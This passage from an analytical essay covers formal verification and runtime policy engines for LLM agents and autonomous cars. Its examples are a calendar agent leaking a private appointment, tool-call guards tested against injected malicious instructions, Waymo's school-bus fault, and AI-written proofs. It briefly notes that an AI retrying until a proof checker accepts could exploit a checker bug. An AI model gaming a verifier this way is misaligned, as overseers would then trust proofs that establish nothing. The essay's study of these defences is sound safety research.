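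Suppose the calendar service labels the medical appointment "public", perhaps because that is its default. The blocking rule applies only to private data, so the agent can tell Bob about the appointment without breaking the rule. The policy engine has a false process model, as the delivery robot did when a strap pressed on its door switch.

Whether Alloy would find this leak depends on how the engineer defines a leak. The check passes if a leak means that data labelled private reached Bob. If the model instead records who may see the appointment separately from its label, as the cruise control model did with the gap and the controller's record of it, the analyser should find the leak within a few steps.

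The privacy specification defines privacy by attendance, so a good repair would be for the engine to ignore the service's label and read the attendee list, which contains only the user. This would fail if the user had invited the whole team by mistake, but then the team would already have seen the title. The opposite error, such as a public holiday labelled private, leaks nothing, but it causes needless prompts or blocked emails. For doubtful cases, Doshi and colleagues suggest the value "unsure", which triggers a confirmation.

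### When privacy and notification conflict

The two specifications conflict even when every label is right. To find the scheduling clash at noon, the agent has to list the user's events, including the medical appointment. Once it has moved the meeting, the notification specification requires an email to Bob, while strict tracking forbids one. In Thomas's terms, both sending the email and not sending it are hazardous. The most conservative policy in the study, which forbids all emails after the agent has listed events, would cause this conflict whenever the agent then moved a meeting with other attendees.

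Blocking the email at that point does harm because the meeting has already moved and Bob doesn't know. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes a similar pattern in a study of customer-service agents, where stopping most individually unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safely completed task. The engine should instead hold the update until it has a notification it can permit, then carry out both. It may also have to send the notification itself, since it can block a call but can't make a language model request one.

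Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or using approved templates. A template such as "Our meeting has moved to 3 p.m." could take all its details from the meeting's entry. The new time would still count as private, because the agent chose it based on the appointment and the specification treats anything derived from private data as private. Bob also learns that the user is busy at noon.

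Somebody therefore has to authorise the release of the new time. The user's agreement to the move could count as authorisation, but it doesn't authorise the agent to explain why the meeting is moving. The engine should also get that agreement directly from the user. The gate in *NOMOS* (2026) similarly accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, not from the model's own claims.

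### Working policy engines

Hong and colleagues tested enforceable rules on an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical records assistant, but did not build the calendar agent. A program could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74 per cent). Most needed only a simple check, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The programs could not enforce requirements about tone, invented information or common sense. The rules eliminated the violations they covered, which was certain in advance because the same checks defined and blocked them. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the rules as without them, which is a more informative result.

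Only five of the 93 requirements needed rules about information flow or the order of calls, the two kinds the calendar agent depends on. All five came from the medical records assistant, so agents that handle confidential data may need such rules more often than average. Some of that assistant's requirements came from an automated STPA, in which GPT-5 generated 5,138 candidates. The researchers sampled and condensed these to 38 without expert review.

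*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to the engine that Doshi and colleagues planned. Its policies are written in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The paper proves that the engine's decisions match the policy's formal meaning for every possible history of calls, with no bound like Alloy's. The guarantee holds only if the engine's information about the world is accurate and every call with consequences passes through the engine. A wrongly labelled appointment would break the first condition.

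In customer-service tasks with five openly available models, unguarded agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls, and guarded agents executed none. When the engine returned the broken rule and a hint with each refusal, task success was 70.9 per cent, not significantly different from the 72.7 per cent without a guard. In a test of malicious instructions, the engine let agents read data but not change anything. This reduced the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9 to 5.9 per cent, but it also reduced success on legitimate tasks from 53.1 to 12.5 per cent.

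A correct engine can still enforce the wrong rule for the hazard. An example policy in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) blocks a message if it goes to an external recipient, carries sensitive information and has been influenced by untrusted input. This policy is a reasonable defence against data theft, but it would allow the email to Bob because he is a colleague and no untrusted text was involved.

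### Tool calls and movements in traffic

Enforcing a rule on a tool call is easier than enforcing one on a car. A call is a tool's name and arguments in a fixed format, so the engine can read an email recipient's address exactly, whereas a car has to estimate a pedestrian's position from sensor data. The engine can also hold an email for a minute while it checks, and if it refuses, the email stays unsent. A car at 20 metres per second travels 10 metres during a half-second check, and if a monitor rejects its command, it needs a safe replacement because it is still moving.

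The exact form doesn't cover what an email means. Deciding whether "I have to be at the clinic" reveals too much requires interpretation, like deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian. Information-flow rules avoid the question by tracking where the text came from, but they block some harmless emails as a result.

Other calls have unpredictable effects even though their form is exact. A shell command that runs a script may change any number of files, and LEANGUARD blocks such commands because it can't model what they do. Tether runs each command in a disposable layer over the file system, holds back its network requests, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits everything it observed. A car can't try a manoeuvre and then discard the result, so its software has to predict what the manoeuvre will do.

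## The argument for proving safety constraints

Engineers have proved constraints about ground robots, aircraft advisories and software agents, but companies only test most of the safety constraints in their products. The case for proving more of them has five premises:

1. Engineers can write some safety constraints exactly.
2. Testing cannot establish those constraints for every case.
3. A proof covers every behaviour of the model.
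4. The model matches the system and its surroundings well enough.
5. The cost is acceptable.

If all five hold for a constraint, a company that only tests it is taking an avoidable risk. A good constraint to check them against is the one Waymo's cars violated, which requires a car to stay stopped for a school bus with its signals on.

### The school-bus rule in logic

If X means "at the next step", the duty to stay stopped is

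G ((stopped and signals on) → X (stopped or signals off))

If the car is standing still at one step while the signals are on, then at the next step either it is still standing or the signals have gone off. Because this applies at every step, the car can't leave until the signals go off. NEUROSTAR's formula for Virginia's law instead used "until", which in its usual form also requires the signals to go off eventually. If a bus broke down and its lights never stopped flashing, a car that waited forever would violate the formula.

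The requirement to stop must also specify a distance. A car travelling at 13 metres per second needs about 12 metres to stop, even if it immediately brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the red lights come on when the car is 5 metres away, it cannot stop in time. The engineer would have to calculate the stopping distance, as in the example of the robot and the wall.

So the first premise holds for this rule, but whoever writes it exactly has to decide which duty comes first when two conflict. If an ambulance comes up behind the waiting car, the formula forbids the car to move forward and let the ambulance through, which is the sort of thing Waymo's feature for priority vehicles was meant to do. A proof can show that the car follows the rule even if that decision was a bad one.

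### Proving the wrong requirement

A constraint can also be exact but wrong. Leveson and Thomas argue that accidents can come from interactions among components that "have not failed and, in fact, satisfy their requirements". In one of their examples, a Navy pilot on a planned test aimed at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute a different missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. A correct proof that the software always chose a missile with a clear path would not have prevented the launch.

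Leveson mainly criticises the practice of analysing components separately, and a proof about one program is an example of this. But she isn't opposed to formal methods. She co-wrote the 2015 cruise control study, which followed STPA with model checking.

The best reply to her objection is to do the hazard analysis first and the formal verification second. For the missile, hazard analysis would start from the hazard of a live missile leaving the aircraft during a test. Anyone could name that hazard without knowing about the substitution rule. Checking a model that included both the pilot's command and the software's rule would then produce the accident as a counterexample. Hazards are often easy to state, but it is harder to find out how they could happen, and searching the model helps with that.

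Checking a safety constraint against a model works only if the model includes the relevant failures. For the Mars Polar Lander, the constraint would be that the engines must not stop while the craft is high above the ground. If the engineer let the leg sensors give any reading while the legs unfolded, the check would find the sequence of events that probably destroyed the lander, but it would find no violation if the engineer assumed that a contact signal always meant contact.

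Writing a formal model can also expose mistakes before anyone has proved anything. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an Anthropic engineer had an AI model formalise the code of a software kit. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but point out that a run like this doesn't establish that the code is correct, because a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They are right on this point, although their company sells verification services and so they have an interest in saying that experts are still needed.

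### What years of testing missed

A critic of the second premise could say that checking every case is unnecessary. People accept some risk from cars, and engineers can measure how often common failures happen in a large fleet. Tests also run on the real machine, and for some constraints this evidence is enough.

Testing is less convincing for a rule inside a program. Waymo's school-bus fault came from an old feature that became dangerous when a new release changed the cars' predictions. The feature could have passed earlier tests, and the next release could create another untested combination.

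Ordinary software provides better evidence, because engineers have tested some of it heavily. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program huge numbers of automatically altered inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs use. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem published proofs about 123 of these libraries, written by Anthropic's model Claude. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the attempt to prove the libraries free of crashes uncovered hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One of these errors could make the library libexpat write past the end of its allotted memory.

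Each proof covers every input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer will ever test a meaningful share of them.

The hundreds of errors are strong evidence that heavy testing leaves faults behind, but weaker evidence that engineers need proofs to find them. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to look for bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. But a search that finds no bugs may have missed one, whereas a completed proof rules out every error of the kind it covers.

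### Trusting the proof checker

The third premise is nearly true by definition if the proof is valid. Since AI-written proofs can run to millions of lines, people rely on a program to check them, and that program can have faults.

*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes an example from the security company Trail of Bits. Lean, the language and proof checker behind LEANGUARD, showed its usual blue check marks beside a very short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The cause was a bug in a function that extracts part of a text string. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 and was outside the kernel, the small core that checks each inference.

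A mathematician would quickly reject that proof, but nobody will read all of a proof with six million lines. An AI system that keeps trying until the checker accepts something might find such a bug by accident. The usual defence is to keep the trusted part of the checker small and check the proof again with a second, independent program.

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) shows how small the part of a proof effort that people must trust can be. Google DeepMind's AI agents proved security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against a specification that people have approved. The agents generated about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor, or one line to review for every 250 lines of proof. That is still a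 lot to read, and a mistake in those 26,000 lines could make a valid proof worthless.

Such mistakes do happen. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating-system kernel, and a bug found during the project in the RISC-V processor model it relied on. I still consider the third premise the safest of the five, because a faulty checker is a much smaller worry than a faulty model of a street.

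### What a car believes about a bus

For a car that has already stopped, the school-bus rule depends on three statements:

| Statement | In logic | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The car's record of the signals is right | G (signals on → recorded on) | Tests, which leave some failure rate |
| The software never orders the car to leave while it records the signals as on | G (recorded on → not depart) | Proof about the program |
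| The car stays still unless the software orders it to leave | G (not depart → stopped) | Proof from assumptions about the brakes and the slope, plus tests of those assumptions |

If all three are true, the car stays stopped while the signals are on. An engineer can prove the second but not the first, for the same reason that nobody can prove a car's network will recognise every pedestrian.

The fault behind Waymo's recall violated the second statement. An attempted proof would have failed, and a model checker would have returned a short counterexample in which the car records that the signals are on and that it is blocking the bus, and then drives away.

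The incident of 12 January 2026 was different, because the car left after a remote agent gave a wrong answer. If the software treated that answer as its own belief, the second statement was true throughout, and proving it would not have prevented the incident.

Waymo traced only 12 citations to the recall fault, so a proved rule would have prevented at most 12 of Austin's 19 violations up to mid-November 2025, though it would still have been well worth having.

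Engineers can also choose a stronger rule to prove. The car's record could have three values: on, off and unsure. "Never leave while the record is on" allows an unsure car to go. The alternative is

G (depart → recorded off)

which keeps an unsure car where it is. This is about as easy to prove and safer for children, although more cars will get stuck behind vehicles that aren't school buses. It still depends on what the software accepts as evidence that the signals are off. If one word from a remote agent is enough, a car with this rule could have done the same thing on 12 January.

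### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument about AI systems in general and proposes a framework with three parts. A world model predicts what effects an AI system's output would have. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier uses the world model to check the output against the specification before the output takes effect.

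In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into symbols accurately enough. For example, before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, JPL engineers used a formal tool to check that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 per cent of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

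Dickson thinks the problem gets much worse for biological dangers. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. Even if someone proved that a DNA-synthesis machine was safe, a buyer couldn't easily tell whether the machine they received matched the one in the proof.

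Part of this criticism doesn't apply to the 2024 proposal. Martinez Suñe replied that the proposal doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero, because the specification can include a probability of harm and the aim is to put a limit on the risk. This is a weaker claim than the word "guaranteed" suggests.

Ammann's more important reply, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), is that the world model has to be sound but not exact. A sound model never rules out something that can really happen. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, a verifier could check the virus's proteins instead of simulating a body. It would reject the virus if any protein might help it enter a human cell, though this would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann would add a runtime monitor that switches to a more cautious backup system when the world stops behaving as the model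 predicts.

Ammann's reply did not persuade the researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* makes criticisms similar to Dickson's. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and dismissed the idea that anyone could build sound models that were also informative enough to be useful. Hatfield-Dodds added that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

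A safety proof that depends on assumptions is still worth having, and a monitor can check some of those assumptions, as ModelPlex does for a ground robot.

The doubt about useful models is much harder to answer. The ground robot shows that they exist for simple motion, since its model allows for people walking in any direction at up to a known top speed. But the robot had to creep through doorways as a result. A sound model for the school-bus rule would have to treat every large stopped vehicle as a bus with its signals on until the car had ruled that out, so cars would wait behind a lot of delivery lorries. The car would also have to detect the vehicle, and to rule out a bus it would need the same cameras whose readings might be wrong.

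Ammann accepts that the approach suits fields that scientists understand well, such as the control of electricity grids, and doesn't recommend it for chatbots. Driving is only partly such a field. Engineers understand braking very well, but they have no comparable theory of what a school bus looks like through a wet camera lens.

As Dickson says, a proof can't guarantee what will happen on the road, but the rules in a vehicle's program are still worth proving, since one of them led to the Waymo recall.

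### Twenty person-years, then 102 days

For a long time, the simplest objection to proving safety constraints was cost. Verifying the *seL4* kernel, the core of an operating system, was a landmark for the field. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), it took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Few companies would pay for that much work on a small program, let alone on the software in a car.

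The xv6 project used AI agents to verify a kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof took 102 days from the first idea to the finished theorem, so even ten people working throughout that time would have spent less than three person-years. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of the kernel, compared with 23 for seL4, but its length matters less now that people don't have to write the lines. The project also found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would have crashed it.

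Anthropic and Theorem have made the largest formal verification effort so far. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents it as evidence that AI has removed the need for years of expert effort. OpenNET puts the total at about 180 million lines of proof, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions.

People can easily read too much into numbers like these. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but gains little confidence from hearing that someone has verified a system, because people mean so many different things by "verified". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs in this case cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzzer feeds data into a library. They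 show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program exits normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing an assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code). The proofs hold for a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

These properties are valuable because attackers often exploit memory errors. But the proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never use. They also establish very little about whether the output is right, so a picture decoder that returned a blank image for every file could pass.

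The choice of property also largely explains how the researchers could cover 123 libraries. "Doesn't crash" means the same thing for every program, so they could turn existing fuzz tests into specifications automatically, without working out what each library was for.

AI systems have also proved properties specific to one program. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a data compression library, follows its published standard. The proofs about Signal show, among other things, that someone who steals a key can't use it to read earlier messages. In that project, people guided the agent that wrote the specifications.

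These results weaken one of Dickson's predictions. In 2024 Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but thought major help with the whole process would come only with superintelligence, because modelling and specification were harder. For software, that help has come sooner. However, a processor has a manual that describes what every instruction does, and a zlib file has a written standard, while an engineer modelling traffic has no such document to work from.

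### What a vehicle would still need

A proof that the software never crashes would not have stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses. The software carried out a bad rule and, as far as anyone has reported, didn't crash or misuse its memory. Anthropic calls this kind of fault a logic bug, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Before anyone can prove that a car follows those rules, someone has to write them down, and hazard analysis is a good way to find them.

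The programs are also quite different. Each test program in the Anthropic project is single-threaded, meaning it does one thing at a time, and it exits after reading an input. A car runs many programs at once for hours, and they exchange messages whose order can vary. Some of the car's constraints also have deadlines. A braking program that always gave the right answer two seconds late would kill people even if it satisfied the property that the software never crashes.

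The processor is less of an obstacle to proof than it was. Chaudhuri and colleagues worked with code for 64-bit ARM processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, the processor family that most desktop computers use and one considerably harder to model than RISC-V. But a car's perception software consists largely of neural networks, and the difficulty with those is knowing what to prove.

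A company doesn't need to verify all of this at once. It could send every command to drive on after stopping for a school bus through one small program that enforces the rule, much as a policy engine checks an agent's tool calls. If that program had 500 lines and needed as much proof per line as xv6, the proof would be about 120,000 lines long, shorter than seL4's. The engineers would also have to show that no such command could reach the motor without passing through the program, and repeat the check whenever a new release changed the program or anything it relied on.

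That would make the fifth premise easy to accept for the car's decision to leave. Most of the work would be in measuring how often the car's record of the signals is wrong in rain, at dusk, and when other cars pass between it and the bus.
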